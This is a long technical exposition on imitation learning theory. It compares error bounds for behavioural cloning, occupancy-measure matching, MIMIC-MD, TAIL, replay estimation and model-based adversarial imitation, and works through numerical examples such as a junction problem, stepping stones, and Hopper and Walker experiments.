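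Xu and colleagues illustrate the target with a two-step problem. At each step, an agent that follows the expert is in a rare state with probability 0.01 and a common state with probability 0.99. Of 100 demonstrations, two start in the rare state and one is there at step 2. The raw frequencies are therefore wrong by 0.01 for each state at step 1 and exactly right at step 2, a total error of 0.02. Suppose the first half of the demonstrations includes one that starts in the rare state but none that is there at step 2. The learner can then calculate every probability exactly except that of the rare state at step 2, which it estimates from the second half as one in 50, or 0.02. The total error is now 0.01, half that of the raw frequencies. The target probabilities at step 2 add up to 1.01, so no policy can match them perfectly, but the algorithm only has to find the closest match.

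A linear program can still be too large to solve in practice. Xu and colleagues report that its memory use is on the order of |S|²|A|²H². They left MIMIC-MD out of their experiments because it ran out of memory on a 128-gigabyte machine when episodes had 100 steps or more.

Their alternative, TAIL, finds the match by adversarial imitation learning. It keeps a reward between −1 and 1 for every step, state and action. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current rewards and computes that policy's occupancy measure. It then raises the reward of every state-action pair that the policy visits less often than the target and lowers the reward of those it visits more often. At the end, it averages the occupancy measures from all rounds and returns the single policy that produces this average.

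TAIL needs memory only of order |S||A|H and has the same guarantee as MIMIC-MD up to logarithmic factors. However, it takes many rounds, of order H²|S||A|/ε² for a gap of ε. With 20 states, two actions, 100 steps and a gap of 2, that is about 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants, and each round requires solving a planning problem.

TAIL does not force the learner to copy the expert anywhere. It doesn't need to because the target already contains the exact consequences of the expert's known actions, and departing from those actions usually makes the match worse. The improvement over plain matching therefore comes from a more accurate estimate of the expert's occupancy measure. This fits the earlier result that, with known dynamics, imitating the expert is about as hard as estimating the expert's value. Replay estimation, by Swamy and colleagues, applies the same idea with simulated episodes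 instead of exact probabilities.

### Comparing the three bounds

With constants dropped, the bounds on the gap are |S|H²/N for cloning, H√(|S|/N) for plain matching and |S|H^(3/2)/N for MIMIC-MD. For 20 states and 100 steps, they give the following values:

| Demonstrations | Cloning | Matching | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 14 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
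| 200,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

The gap can't exceed 100 in this task, so cloning's bound is uninformative at 1,000 demonstrations. Matching's bound is about 14, while MIMIC-MD's formula gives 20. MIMIC-MD's full guarantee is the smaller of these two, so it is also about 14.

The last two formulas are equal when

|S|H^(3/2)/N = H√(|S|/N), which gives √N = √(|S|H) and so N = |S|H.

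In the example this is 2,000 demonstrations. At the same number, cloning's bound falls to H and starts to say something. Below it, |S|H/N is greater than 1, so the proof can't rule out that the expert leaves the seen states in every episode. The bounds for cloning and matching are equal when

|S|H²/N = H√(|S|/N), which gives √N = H√|S| and so N = |S|H².

This is 200,000 demonstrations in the example. Between the two crossovers, matching's bound is better than cloning's but worse than MIMIC-MD's. For any number of demonstrations, MIMIC-MD's formula is smaller than cloning's by a factor of √H, which is 10 here.

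For a gap of 5, or 5% of the maximum reward, the formulas give a requirement of 40,000 demonstrations for cloning, 8,000 for matching and 4,000 for MIMIC-MD. If the task becomes longer and the allowed gap stays at 5% of the maximum, the requirement grows in proportion to H for cloning and √H for MIMIC-MD, but stays at 8,000 for matching. Matching and MIMIC-MD have equal requirements at 400 steps, and matching has the better guarantee for longer tasks. MIMIC-MD's more accurate estimate is therefore most useful when the learner needs a small gap in absolute terms or has many demonstrations relative to the length of the task.

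The constants also matter. With those from the simple proofs given here and in the previous sections, the bounds at 10,000 demonstrations are 3.7 for cloning, 4.5 for matching and 1.6 for MIMIC-MD, so cloning now has a lower bound than matching. The table is reliable for seeing how each bound changes with H and N, but not for ranking two methods whose numbers are close.

These numbers are all worst-case bounds, and each method has a different worst-case problem. Xu and colleagues tested the methods on two small problems. In one, the agent stays in its starting state for the whole episode, and only the expert's action earns a reward. The gap of the matching methods by Abbeel and Ng and by Syed and Schapire shrank roughly as 1/√N, as their bounds suggest, while TAIL's shrank much faster. Cloning also improved quickly, and its gap grew only linearly with the horizon because a mistake in this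 problem does not lead to other states.

The other was a version of the dead-end problem. Cloning's gap grew with the square of the horizon, and the matching methods did better than their bounds, with gaps that shrank roughly as 1/N. Judging by the bounds alone, cloning should have won here for large N. Xu and colleagues suggest that many simulated robot tasks resemble this problem, since a robot that falls over often earns nothing for the rest of the episode. They offer this as a reason matching often beats cloning in practice.

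The table also assumes that the expert may follow an unrelated rule at every step. If the expert in the example instead uses the same rule throughout and there are two actions, there are 2²⁰ possible deterministic policies. The bound by Foster and colleagues, H log|Π| / N, is then 0.14 at 10,000 demonstrations, again without constants. This is well below the table's 2.0 for MIMIC-MD, and cloning achieves it without knowing the dynamics.

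## What is the best possible guarantee, and which assumptions improve it?

MIMIC-MD's bound on the imitation gap, |S|H^(3/2)/N, still grows faster than the horizon H. In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this growth if the expert may be any deterministic policy and the reward any function between 0 and 1. If N is at least 6H, for every learner there is a three-state problem in which the learner's gap is at least of order H^(3/2)/N with some fixed probability.

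### An unpredictable expert at a junction

The four states are a waiting state, a choice state, a left state and a right state. At each step, an agent in the waiting state moves to the choice state with probability 1/N and otherwise stays where it is. In the choice state, the agent goes left or right, then stays in that state until the episode ends. Each step in the left state earns 1 point, and no other step earns anything. The learner knows the dynamics but not the reward. The expert's action in the choice state depends on the step and follows no pattern, as if a coin had been flipped in advance for each step.

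A demonstration reveals the entry for step t only if the train is at the junction at that step. When the horizon is much shorter than N, this happens with a probability of about 1/N, so all N demonstrations miss the entry with a probability of about 37%. On average, the learner is therefore missing more than a third of the list. A larger N does not help, because the hard problem for a larger N has a rarer junction.

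The expert's chance of being in the left siding at step t is about 1/N times the number of left turns listed before step t. About 0.37t of the entries before step t are unknown coin flips, so the number of left turns has a standard deviation of about 0.3√t, and the expert's chance has a standard deviation of about 0.3√t/N. These errors add up over the episode, because a train that turned left at step 10 is still in the left siding at step 90. This makes the expert's total reward uncertain by about 0.18H^(3/2)/N. With 100 steps and 1,000 demonstrations, the expert earns about 2.4 points on average over the possible lists, and about 0.17 points of uncertainty remain whatever the learner does.

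With known dynamics, imitating the expert is about as hard as estimating its value, so this uncertainty leads to an imitation gap. A policy with a middling value falls short of the expert if the unseen entries contain more left turns than expected. If they contain fewer, the policy beats the expert under this reward but falls short under the opposite one, which is given everywhere except in the left siding. The learner can't tell which reward is the true one.

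Knowing the dynamics helps here. In the dead-end problem where cloning fails, every wrong guess loses reward, so the expected loss at step t is of order t/N. At the junction, wrong guesses to the left partly cancel wrong guesses to the right, so the error is of order √t/N.

### Two states, three states and many

The three-state version has no main line. The train sits in one of the sidings and occasionally passes through the junction, where the driver again picks a siding.

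The problem is easier with two states, where MIMIC-MD's average gap is at most of order H log H / N. If the demonstrations include both states at a given step, the learner knows the expert's whole rule there and can carry its estimate of the expert's position forward without adding error. If they lack one state, that state is almost certainly rare. The expert is then nearly always in the other state, so the learner knows its position to within about 1/N, up to a logarithmic factor, and earlier errors no longer matter. A third state removes this advantage. If the expert is in each of two states about half the time and in the third with probability 1/N, the data may lack the third state while the split between the other two is still uncertain by about 1/√N.

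The lower bound has no factor |S|, although MIMIC-MD's upper bound does. An older lower bound for known transitions, from 2020, is of order |S|H/N. For 20 states and 100 steps, with constants dropped, the newer lower bound is 1,000/N, the older one is 2,000/N, and the upper bound is 20,000/N. The bounds therefore show how the guarantee depends on the horizon, but in this example the upper bound is still about ten times the larger lower bound.

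### What an optimal expert adds

The lower bound applies to the gap on a single dataset. Averaged over datasets, the gap at the junction can be much smaller, because the learner's gains on some datasets offset its losses on others. Rajaraman and colleagues describe a policy whose average gap at the junction is of order H log(NH)/N.

This policy divides the episode into blocks of steps, each long enough that the demonstrations almost certainly include some visits to the junction within it. If the expert turned left on seven of the ten visits recorded in a block, the learner turns left with probability 0.7 throughout that block, even at steps where the demonstrations include the expert's choice. Averaged over datasets, the learner's share of left turns matches the expert's almost exactly, but it can be wrong on a single dataset, and a user normally has only one.

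If the expert is optimal for the true reward, a small average gap implies that the gap is small with high probability. The learner cannot beat an optimal expert, so the gap is never negative. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative gap with average g exceeds 100g at most 1% of the time, so the gap here is at most of order H log(NH)/N with probability at least 99%. The learner does not need to know the reward for this bound to hold. The argument also works for a nearly optimal expert, because the learner can beat such an expert only slightly.

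The junction problem shows why the earlier proof fails for an optimal expert. If only the left siding gives reward, an optimal expert always turns left, so a single visit to the junction is enough to learn the whole list. If the reward is instead given for whichever turn is on the list, an unpredictable expert can be optimal. But then the train can earn reward only at the junction, where it is with probability of about 1/N at each step, so little reward is at stake.

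Without known dynamics, assuming an optimal expert does not improve the worst case, which is still of order |S|H²/N. But the assumption may matter in practice. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL that tries to recover the expert's reward, uses the assumption, while GAIL does not. They suggest that algorithms that use it could perform much better over long horizons.

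### Matching one state at a time

The block policy is specific to the junction. For general problems, the same paper offers MIMIC-MIXTURE, which matches the expert's probability of being in one chosen state at one chosen step.

Suppose the learner copies the expert wherever the expert's action is known. Among the policies that do this, it uses the known dynamics to find the one that reaches the chosen state most often, say with probability 0.5, and the one that reaches it least often, say with probability 0.1. The expert's probability must lie between the two. If it is 0.3, the learner can match it by flipping a fair coin at the start of each episode to choose between the two policies.

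The learner has to estimate the 0.3 from recordings, and the obvious way to do this introduces a bias. Suppose the expert reaches the state with probability 0.5, the highest that any mix of policies can achieve. The recorded frequency will sometimes be 0.55 and sometimes 0.45. The learner has to lower the 0.55 to 0.5 but keeps the 0.45, so on average it reaches the state too rarely. This bias can be of order √H/N. MIMIC-MD has a similar weakness because it looks for the closest match that some policy can achieve.

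MIMIC-MIXTURE sets the mix to Z/Y, where Y is a number of demonstrations and Z counts some of those same demonstrations, so the mix is always between 0 and 1. At the junction, Y could be the number of demonstrations that pass through it and Z the number that turn left. In other problems, the algorithm decides at random which demonstrations to count, with probabilities chosen so that the average of Z/Y is exactly the right mix whenever Y is not zero.

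An error in the average can arise only if Y is zero. If x is the difference between the highest and lowest achievable probabilities, Y is zero with probability e^(−Nx/2), and the error is then at most x. The bias is thus at most

x · e^(−Nx/2) ≤ 2/(eN) ≈ 0.74/N.

If x is large, the data almost certainly contain a demonstration to count, and if x is small, a wrong mix does little harm. This bound does not depend on the horizon. For problems with three states, an optimal expert and a reward only at the last step, Rajaraman and colleagues combine MIMIC-MIXTURE with MIMIC-MD to get a gap of order 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, with probability 99%. If the expert need not be optimal, no algorithm can achieve a better rate than √H/N with high probability.

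However, different states may need different mixes. If a single policy matched every state's probability to within order 1/N on average, its average gap would be of order |S|H/N, which is linear in the horizon. Rajaraman and colleagues left open whether such a policy always exists. A limited search of later papers found no answer, though one may exist.

### When a mistake is final

Many simulated robot tasks end when the robot falls over. In 2022, Xu and colleagues studied a class of problems modelled on such tasks, in which every state is either good or bad. In a good state, the expert's action can lead to any good state, and every other action leads to a bad one. Nothing leads back from a bad state. For these problems, the average gap of plain matching is at most of order

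min{1, √(|S|/N)},

which does not depend on the horizon. The dead-end problem that is hardest for cloning belongs to this class.

To see how matching does this, imagine a robot that starts on one of two stepping stones, X or Y, with equal probability and has to jump twice. The correct jump earns 1 point and lands on X or Y with equal probability. Any other jump lands in the water, where the robot stays. The learner has two demonstrations, and both happen to start on X. After the first jump, one is on X and the other is on Y.

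Cloning has no data for Y at step 1, so it guesses between two possible jumps. It falls in at the first step in a quarter of all episodes and loses 0.5 points on average. For the matching learner, let β be the probability of jumping correctly from Y at step 1. The mismatch at step 1 is the same for every β, because no demonstration starts on Y. At step 2, the learner is on each stone with probability (1 + β)/4 and in the water with probability (1 − β)/2, while the demonstrations are on each stone half the time. The absolute differences add up to 1 − β, which is smallest at β = 1, so the learner can infer the correct jump at step 1 from the recordings of step 2.

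The general proof works backwards from the end of the episode. At every step before the last, the expert's action matches that step at least as well as any other action, and it matches all later steps better, because a wrong action moves probability from good states to bad ones, which the expert never visits. The learner therefore takes the expert's action in every good state, whether or not the demonstrations include it. The last step has no later step to correct it, so the learner can make a mistake there, but this loses at most 1 point. Because the learner recovers the expert's actions, the result holds for any reward between 0 and 1.

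The usual analysis misses this effect because it bounds the gap by the sampling error in the recorded frequencies. In the earlier test with 20 states, one of them a dead end, the absolute errors in those frequencies added up to 1,895 out of a possible 2,000, but matching lost only 0.7 of 1,000 points. The loss hardly changed as the horizon varied from 100 to 2,000 steps.

Xu and colleagues also tested both methods on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to jump forward. With a single demonstration, the average gaps over five runs were:

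| Steps in the episode | Cloning | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

Matching's results are all close to zero relative to the variation between runs. Cloning did as well in the shortest episodes but much worse in the longer ones, and its gap was still 1,397 with ten demonstrations of 1,000 steps. Hopper fits the theory only loosely because a slightly different push does not always make the robot fall. The researchers expect their analysis to extend to problems with several safe actions if the reward depends only on the state.

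A solver rarely finds the exact best match, and small errors could compound. If the total mismatch is within ε of the minimum, the bound rises by 8ε/c, up to a constant. Here c is the probability of reaching one good state from another after first taking the expert's action, minimized over all pairs of good states and all later steps. In the 20-state problem, ε/c stayed near 0.43 for all four horizons, so the bound still did not grow with episode length.

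Cloning's bound of |S|H²/N falls below √(|S|/N) once there are more than |S|H⁴ demonstrations, which is two billion for 20 states and 100 steps. Xu and colleagues add that a small change to the matching algorithm improves its bound to order |S|/N, which is better than cloning's for any number of demonstrations.

The advantage disappears in the problems mentioned earlier where actions don't affect the next state. Later recordings then contain no information about earlier choices, and matching splits into H separate one-step problems. The gap for the worst of the equally good matches is exactly the expected total variation distance between the recorded and true frequencies, summed over the steps. If the learner picks among the best matches at random, its average gap can be of order H · min{1, √(|S|/N)}, which is again linear in H. The researchers consider such isolated states rare in practice.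 Many real tasks probably lie between the two extremes, with some mistakes that affect later states and others, such as an unnecessarily noisy movement, that don't.

### One rule for the whole episode

The H^(3/2) lower bound depends on an expert that can change its rule at every step. The dynamics and reward at the junction stay the same, so the problem is hard only because the expert's turns can vary. If the expert always turned the same way, one recorded visit to the junction would be enough. The N demonstrations contain about H visits in total, so with 100 steps the learner would almost certainly see one.

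This is why the log-loss result of Foster and colleagues can give cloning a better guarantee than MIMIC-MD's. For a deterministic expert, the guarantees compare as follows, up to constants and logarithmic factors in N:

| Expert's rule | Demonstrations only | Known dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| May differ at every step | \|S\|H²/N | \|S\|H^(3/2)/N, and no better than H^(3/2)/N |
| Same at every step | \|S\|H log\|A\| / N | No better than H/N for some policy classes |

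In an intermediate case, a task has k phases with known boundaries, and the expert follows a separate rule in each. The logarithm of the number of policies is then k|S| log|A|, and cloning's bound becomes k|S|H log|A| / N. If we ignore constants and the factor log|A|, MIMIC-MD's bound is smaller only if k exceeds √H, so a task of 100 steps would need more than ten phases.

### Experts that act at random

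All the rates in the table assume a deterministic expert. Suppose instead that the expert flips a coin to choose between two roads and then stays on that road for 100 steps. One road earns 1 point per step and the other earns nothing, so the expert averages 50 points. Among 100 demonstrations, the number on the good road typically differs from 50 by about 5. A learner that sees 45 and copies that share averages 45 points. It knows from the dynamics where each road leads, but it still has to estimate from the demonstrations how often the expert takes each one.

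Foster and colleagues measure this difficulty with a variance, σ². For each action the expert takes, they compare its value with the average value of the expert's choices in that state, assuming that the expert continues afterwards. They square the difference, average it over the expert's episodes and add up the steps. On the two roads, the difference is 50 points either way at the first step and zero afterwards, so σ² is 2,500. The gap of cloning with logarithmic loss is then at most of order

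√(σ² log|Π| / N) + H log N · log|Π| / N.

Without the logarithms, the first term is 5 points for the two roads, matching the direct calculation. In general, σ² is at most the variance of the expert's total reward, which cannot exceed H². If no single action changes the expected total by more than a constant, σ² is at most of order H, and the first term grows no faster than √H.

Randomness in the expert's choices does not by itself slow learning. An expert that chooses at random between equally good actions has zero variance, and the gap again shrinks as 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. This includes every optimal expert, since an optimal expert can randomise only between actions of equal value.

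For other random experts, no algorithm can avoid the slower rate. For any σ² between H and H², Foster and colleagues construct a problem with three states, two actions and two candidate policies in which the gap is at least of order σ/√N with probability at least 1/8. The dynamics are the same for both candidates, so knowing them does not help the learner tell the candidates apart. Querying the expert does not remove the gap either.

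The average gap over datasets can again be much smaller than the gap on a typical dataset. For finitely many states, the 2020 bound by Rajaraman and colleagues on cloning's average gap also covers random experts, but their improvement to H^(3/2) does not. Plain matching works with a random expert, but its bound becomes H√(|S||A|/N) because the learner now has to estimate how often the expert takes each action in each state. It is therefore less clear for random experts than for deterministic ones how far known dynamics can reduce the average gap when N is large.

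A learner that observes the expert only through a list of features also faces a slower rate. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) proves that such a learner may need on the order of 1/((1 − γ)²ε²) demonstrations for an average gap of ε, even if it knows the dynamics. Here rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, so 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the horizon. The number of demonstrations needed by Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm depends on ε and γ in the same way, so no algorithm can improve on that dependence without more information about the expert.

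## Do the guarantees survive large state spaces and a simulator that can only be sampled?

MIMIC-MD requires a table of transition probabilities and demonstrations that repeatedly visit the same states, both of which are usually unavailable in robot learning. A physics engine returns only a single next state each time it runs. Joint angles are continuous, so two recordings of an arm almost never share a state after the start. Dividing the angles and speeds into cells doesn't help much, because a bound proportional to |S| is uninformative for an arm with 10¹⁴ cells.

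Replay estimation, which Swamy and colleagues developed in 2022, relaxes both requirements. It uses simulated episodes in place of exact probabilities, and it replaces the test of whether the demonstrations contain a state with a measure of how far the learner can trust a cloned policy there.

### Replaying the expert in the simulator

The simplest version, for finitely many states, plays the expert's recorded action wherever there is one and restarts when it reaches a state without one. In the drone example, the estimate from the 100 demonstrations was off by five percentage points, a typical error for a sample of that size. If the learner replays the expert's action 10,000 times in the simulator, the typical error falls to half a point. A learner that matches an estimate with that error loses about 0.5 in reward, compared with 4.95 before.

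The general version works as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
2. Clone the expert from D₁. Also use D₁ to build a membership score M(s, t) between 0 and 1, which should be high where the clone is likely to agree with the expert.
3. Run the clone in the simulator many times.
4. At each step of each episode, compute a prefix weight, the product of the membership scores of all states so far.
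5. Estimate the expert's occupancy measure by adding two averages. Simulated episodes count in proportion to their prefix weight w, and the demonstrations in D₂ count in proportion to 1 − w.
6. Find the policy that best matches this estimate, using any moment-matching algorithm.

Suppose the scores along an episode are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 1. The weight at step 4 is 0.45, even though the fourth state's score of 1 indicates full trust in the clone there, because the clone may have reached that state by a route the expert would not have taken. A demonstration in D₂ that passes through the same four states gets weight 0.55. If the score is 1 at every state in D₁ and 0 elsewhere, the method has the same guarantee as MIMIC-MD, up to logarithmic factors.

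### The price of trusting the clone, and of not trusting it

The general bound assumes that the policy class contains the expert's policy and that the reward at each step belongs to a known class of F functions. Let ℓ = log(FH/δ). With unlimited simulated episodes, the gap is, with high probability, at most of order

H · Σₜ E[M(sₜ, t) · TV(expert, clone)] + H · √( (ℓ/N) · Σₜ E[1 − M(sₜ, t)] ),

plus a smaller term that shrinks as 1/N. TV is the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in state sₜ, and the averages are over states that the expert visits.

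The first term is the loss from relying on the clone where it is wrong, and has the same quadratic form as the bound for cloning. The second is the sampling error in the states where the learner relies on raw data. With 100 steps, 1,000 demonstrations and ℓ = 10, and ignoring constants, the second term is 3.2 if the learner relies on the clone in all but one state in a thousand. If it never relies on the clone, the term is 10, since the sum is used in place of a probability and can be capped at 1. The first term adds 1 if the clone is wrong in one of every 10,000 states where the learner relies on it.

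Using R simulated episodes adds an error of about H√(ℓ/R). To keep this below H^(3/2)/N, the learner needs about N²/H episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps, that is 10,000 simulated episodes, so replacing exact probabilities with samples takes little computation at this stage.

### When the learner can tell that the clone is right

The learner must set the scores without seeing the expert's policy. Swamy and colleagues analyse experts that rate every action with a function f_θ(s, a) and take the highest-rated one. The learner knows the form of f_θ and estimates its parameters θ separately for each step.

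Suppose the estimate of θ is within e of the true value, and moving θ by one unit changes any rating by at most L. Each rating is then off by at most Le, and the difference between two ratings by at most 2Le. If the clone rates one action at least 2Le above all the others, that action is also the expert's favourite. For example, if ratings are accurate to within 0.1, ratings of 0.8 and 0.5 are far enough apart to identify the expert's favourite, but ratings of 0.55 and 0.5 are not. Setting M to 1 where the gap is large enough and to 0 elsewhere makes the first term of the bound zero.

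The second term then depends on how often the expert faces a close call. The "weak margin condition" limits this: for small η, the lead is at least η with probability at least e^(−μη), so close calls make up at most a share μη of the states. The constant μ measures how crowded the decision boundaries are and has nothing to do with recoverability. The resulting bound is of order

H^(3/2) · √(μLℓē / N),

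where ē is the average estimation error over the steps. If ē shrinks as 1/N, the whole bound shrinks as H^(3/2)/N.

If estimating the parameters is no harder than predicting the actions, the bound for replay estimation is the bound for matching times √(cloning's bound / H). With 20 states, H = 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, the earlier bounds were 4.5 for matching and 20 for cloning, so the bound for replay estimation is 4.5 × √(20/100) ≈ 2.0, the same as for MIMIC-MD.

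For ratings and rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, Swamy and colleagues prove a bound of order H^(3/2)d^(5/4)/N, up to logarithmic factors, which does not depend on the number of states. Cloning's bound in this setting is dH²/N, which is larger when H exceeds √d. As with MIMIC-MD, the advantage disappears if the expert uses the same weights at every step, since dH/N is then achievable without a simulator.

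The linear result also requires the feature differences between the chosen action and its rivals to cover all directions, with a density that is neither too low nor too high anywhere. If the density were too high near a decision boundary, too many choices would be nearly tied. Too low a density leaves some weights undetermined. For example, if the recordings vary along only one feature, a clone may predict every recorded action even though the data contain no information about the other d − 1 weights. A robot that repeats one narrow motion could easily produce such recordings.

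### Walker and Hopper

The theory does not carry over directly to motor commands. Two policies that command torques of 1.000 and 1.001 have a total variation distance of 1, the same as two policies with nothing in common. In their experiments, Swamy and colleagues therefore based the score on the distance between commands. The ideal score compares the clone's command with the expert's, which would require querying the expert. Their best substitute trains five clones from different random starting weights and uses the largest disagreement between any two. It correlated more closely with the ideal score than did a score based on the variance of the five clones or one based on a network trained to copy the clone's outputs.

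They tested replay estimation on two simulated robots in the PyBullet physics engine, the two-legged Walker and the one-legged Hopper. Episodes lasted about 1,000 steps. The learner had 6, 12 or 18 demonstrations and usually used all but two to train the clones. The learner ran the clone 100 times in the simulator. The main baseline was plain matching with a version of GAIL strengthened by four changes to the discriminator and optimisers, each of which had improved some aspect of it.

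With 12 demonstrations on the standard Walker task, every version of replay estimation nearly matched the expert, while the baseline made little progress. This task is almost deterministic, so the simulator has little randomness to average out, but Swamy and colleagues suggest that the random starting positions were enough for replay to help. They also added noise to the actions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for Walker and 0.1 for Hopper, and replay estimation again outperformed the baseline. After publishing the paper, they fixed bugs and tuned the baseline further, which narrowed the difference in the noisy tasks but left it significant.

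In a third test, the expert always started from rest, and the learner started with a random velocity on the scale of 10⁻⁷. This change markedly reduced cloning's performance, and both replay estimation and plain matching outperformed cloning. All these results are averages over five runs on two robots, and the method needs hand-tuned thresholds for its scores. They are therefore better evidence that replay can help than of how much it will help on a new task.

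### What it costs to learn the dynamics

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions*, study how much interaction with the environment a learner needs when it isn't given the dynamics, assuming finitely many states and a deterministic expert. Their algorithm, MB-TAIL, first explores without any reward until its model can predict the value of every policy under every reward to within a set tolerance. It then estimates how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there. It runs a clone of the expert in the environment to estimate the part that comes from trajectories staying within states seen in half of the demonstrations, and uses the other half to estimate the rest, as in MIMIC-MD. Finally, MB-TAIL finds the policy that best matches this estimate in the learned model.

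For a gap of ε, this takes on the order of |S|H^(3/2)/ε demonstrations, the same as with known transitions. The only additional requirement is interaction, on the order of |S|²|A|H³/ε² episodes. With 20 states, two actions, 100 steps and a gap of 1, the formulas give 20,000 demonstrations and 800 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Cloning needs 200,000 demonstrations and no interaction for the same gap, so this method uses about 4,400 episodes for each demonstration it saves. No physical robot could run that many episodes, but a simulator running 200,000 steps per second would finish them in under five days.

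The worst case is probably far from typical. Xu and colleagues also tested MB-TAIL on the dead-end problem with 100 demonstrations. After about 500 interactions, it had a smaller gap than the matching algorithms by Abbeel and Ng and by Syed and Schapire, which had to estimate the dynamics from the demonstrations alone.

If the designer can sort the states into a few groups, the number of groups replaces |S| in both formulas. Any two states in a group must have the same reward, the same expert action and the same chances of leading to each of the other groups. Positions in a corridor that differ only in the colour of the wall might form such a group. But the designer has to know the grouping in advance, which means knowing which states share a reward even though the reward is unspecified.

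*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* does without a grouping. Its algorithm, MB-AIL, starts with a class R of possible rewards and a class P of possible models. In each round it does three things:

- It chooses a reward that separates its recent behaviour from the expert's.
- It keeps every model that explains the observed transitions nearly as well as the best one.
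- It picks the policy and model, among those that remain, that promise the highest value under the chosen reward.

Choosing the most promising model leads the learner to states where the remaining models' predictions may be too optimistic, and what it observes there rules out some of those models. The final policy is a random choice among the policies from all rounds.

If the total reward of an episode is at most 1, the leading terms in the two costs are

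demonstrations: σ_E² log|R| / ε²

interactions: σ² d log|P| / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. Here σ_E² is the variance of the expert's total reward, σ² is the corresponding variance for the policies involved in learning, and d measures how many times a new state and action can still expose an error that earlier data did not. Demonstrations narrow down the reward, and interaction narrows down the dynamics. If rewards vary little from one episode to the next, as in a nearly deterministic simulator, both costs fall.

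Cloning with a stochastic expert needs on the order of σ_E² log|Π| / ε² demonstrations, so interaction helps by replacing log|Π| with log|R|. Suppose there are a thousand possible rewards and a billion possible models, and every combination has a different best policy. The policy class then has 10¹² members, and cloning needs four times as many demonstrations as the interactive learner. A learner that already knows the dynamics gets the same saving without interaction. The saving disappears if the policy is simple but the reward is complicated, for example when a driver follows a short list of rules whose purpose is hard to describe.

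The paper's lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the factor σ_E²/ε² in the number of demonstrations, however much it interacts. The bound does not settle whether the factor log|R| is necessary.

### Planning can be hard even when the dynamics are known

All these results measure how much data is needed. Matching the expert also takes computation, because most of the algorithms repeatedly search for the best policy under a changing reward. This search is easy when the states fit in a small table, but it can take exponentially long when the simulator can only restart from the beginning.

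*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tree in which the learner chooses one of |A| branches at each of H steps and the expert always takes the leftmost. Each possible reward function is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else. A standard trial-and-error algorithm gets no feedback on whether it is getting closer to that leaf, so it may have to visit all |A|^H leaves, which is about a billion with two branches and 30 steps.

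The demonstrations show which states lie on the expert's path, so Swamy and colleagues reset the simulator to those states. One of their algorithms works backwards from the last step. It starts from states the expert reached at that step and learns a rule for choosing actions there. It then moves back one step at a time, trying actions at each step and letting the rules it has already learned finish the episode. The learner has only one new decision to make at each stage, so it never has to search the whole tree of action sequences.

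Each step takes at most on the order of H³|A|² log(|Π||F|/δ)/ε² interactions, where F is now the whole class of rewards and ε is the allowed error in the matching problem at that step. The bound for all H steps together grows as H⁴. If the classes stay the same size, doubling the horizon from 30 to 60 raises this bound 16-fold, while the number of leaves rises from a billion to a billion billion.

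This saving can reduce accuracy, because a learner that trains only from the expert's states can again have a gap of order εH². In Ross and Bagnell's example, the learner loses about 10 points because of a mistake on the first of 100 steps. If training starts equally often at each step of the demonstrations, the mistake can appear in only one episode out of a hundred, and the average training error is 0.001. Ordinary matching always starts at the first step, so for a given training error its gap grows only linearly with the horizon.

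Swamy and colleagues combine the two in FILTER, which resets to an expert's state with probability α and otherwise runs the learner from the beginning. Its gap is at most the smaller of the two bounds, but they could not prove how quickly a mixed training scheme reduces both errors at once.

In experiments with 25 demonstrations, FILTER found good policies with fewer interactions than ordinary matching in four of five environments. These included simulated walking tasks, in which random actions sometimes replaced the learner's, and two tasks in which a four-legged robot had to cross a large maze. Resetting half the time worked best for walking. Resetting every time worked best in the mazes, which fits the theory because the main difficulty there is finding the way.

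Resets require a simulator that the learner can set to any recorded state, and recordings that contain the full state. A video of a robot arm does not give the joint speeds or the mass of the object it holds. Some physics engines, such as PhysX, can restore a state only approximately when bodies are in contact. On a physical robot, somebody would have to put the arm and every object back in place and restore their motion. So "known dynamics" in the statistical sense may not be enough, because two simulators that follow the same equations can differ exponentially in usefulness if only one permits resets.

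### Small errors in continuous actions

When there are only a few actions, a clone can match the expert exactly for an entire episode. The best guarantees for cloning are based on how many episodes contain any deviation from the expert. A clone that outputs torques or steering angles is slightly wrong at every step, so every episode contains a deviation and the count is uninformative. How well the clone performs depends on whether these small errors die out or grow.

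Suppose a robot's deviation from its path follows x′ = 0.5x + u, where u is the command. Without any command, the deviation halves at each step. The expert stays on the path, so every demonstration shows x = 0 and u = 0. A clone that learns u = 0.7x fits this data perfectly, but under its commands any deviation is multiplied by 1.2 at each step, so a tenth of a millimetre grows to about 90 centimetres in 50 steps.

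In this example, a cautious clone could command u = 0 and let the deviation disappear. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that learners cannot always avoid compounding errors so easily. It constructs a family of problems in which the dynamics and the expert are smooth, deterministic and stable. For every learner whose policy is an average command that varies smoothly with the state, plus simple noise, the error in execution can exceed the best achievable error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. More flexible policies that still depend only on the current state either have the same problem or reduce their error more slowly in execution than on the expert's states. If the dynamics may be unstable, no learner can avoid exponential growth without interaction.

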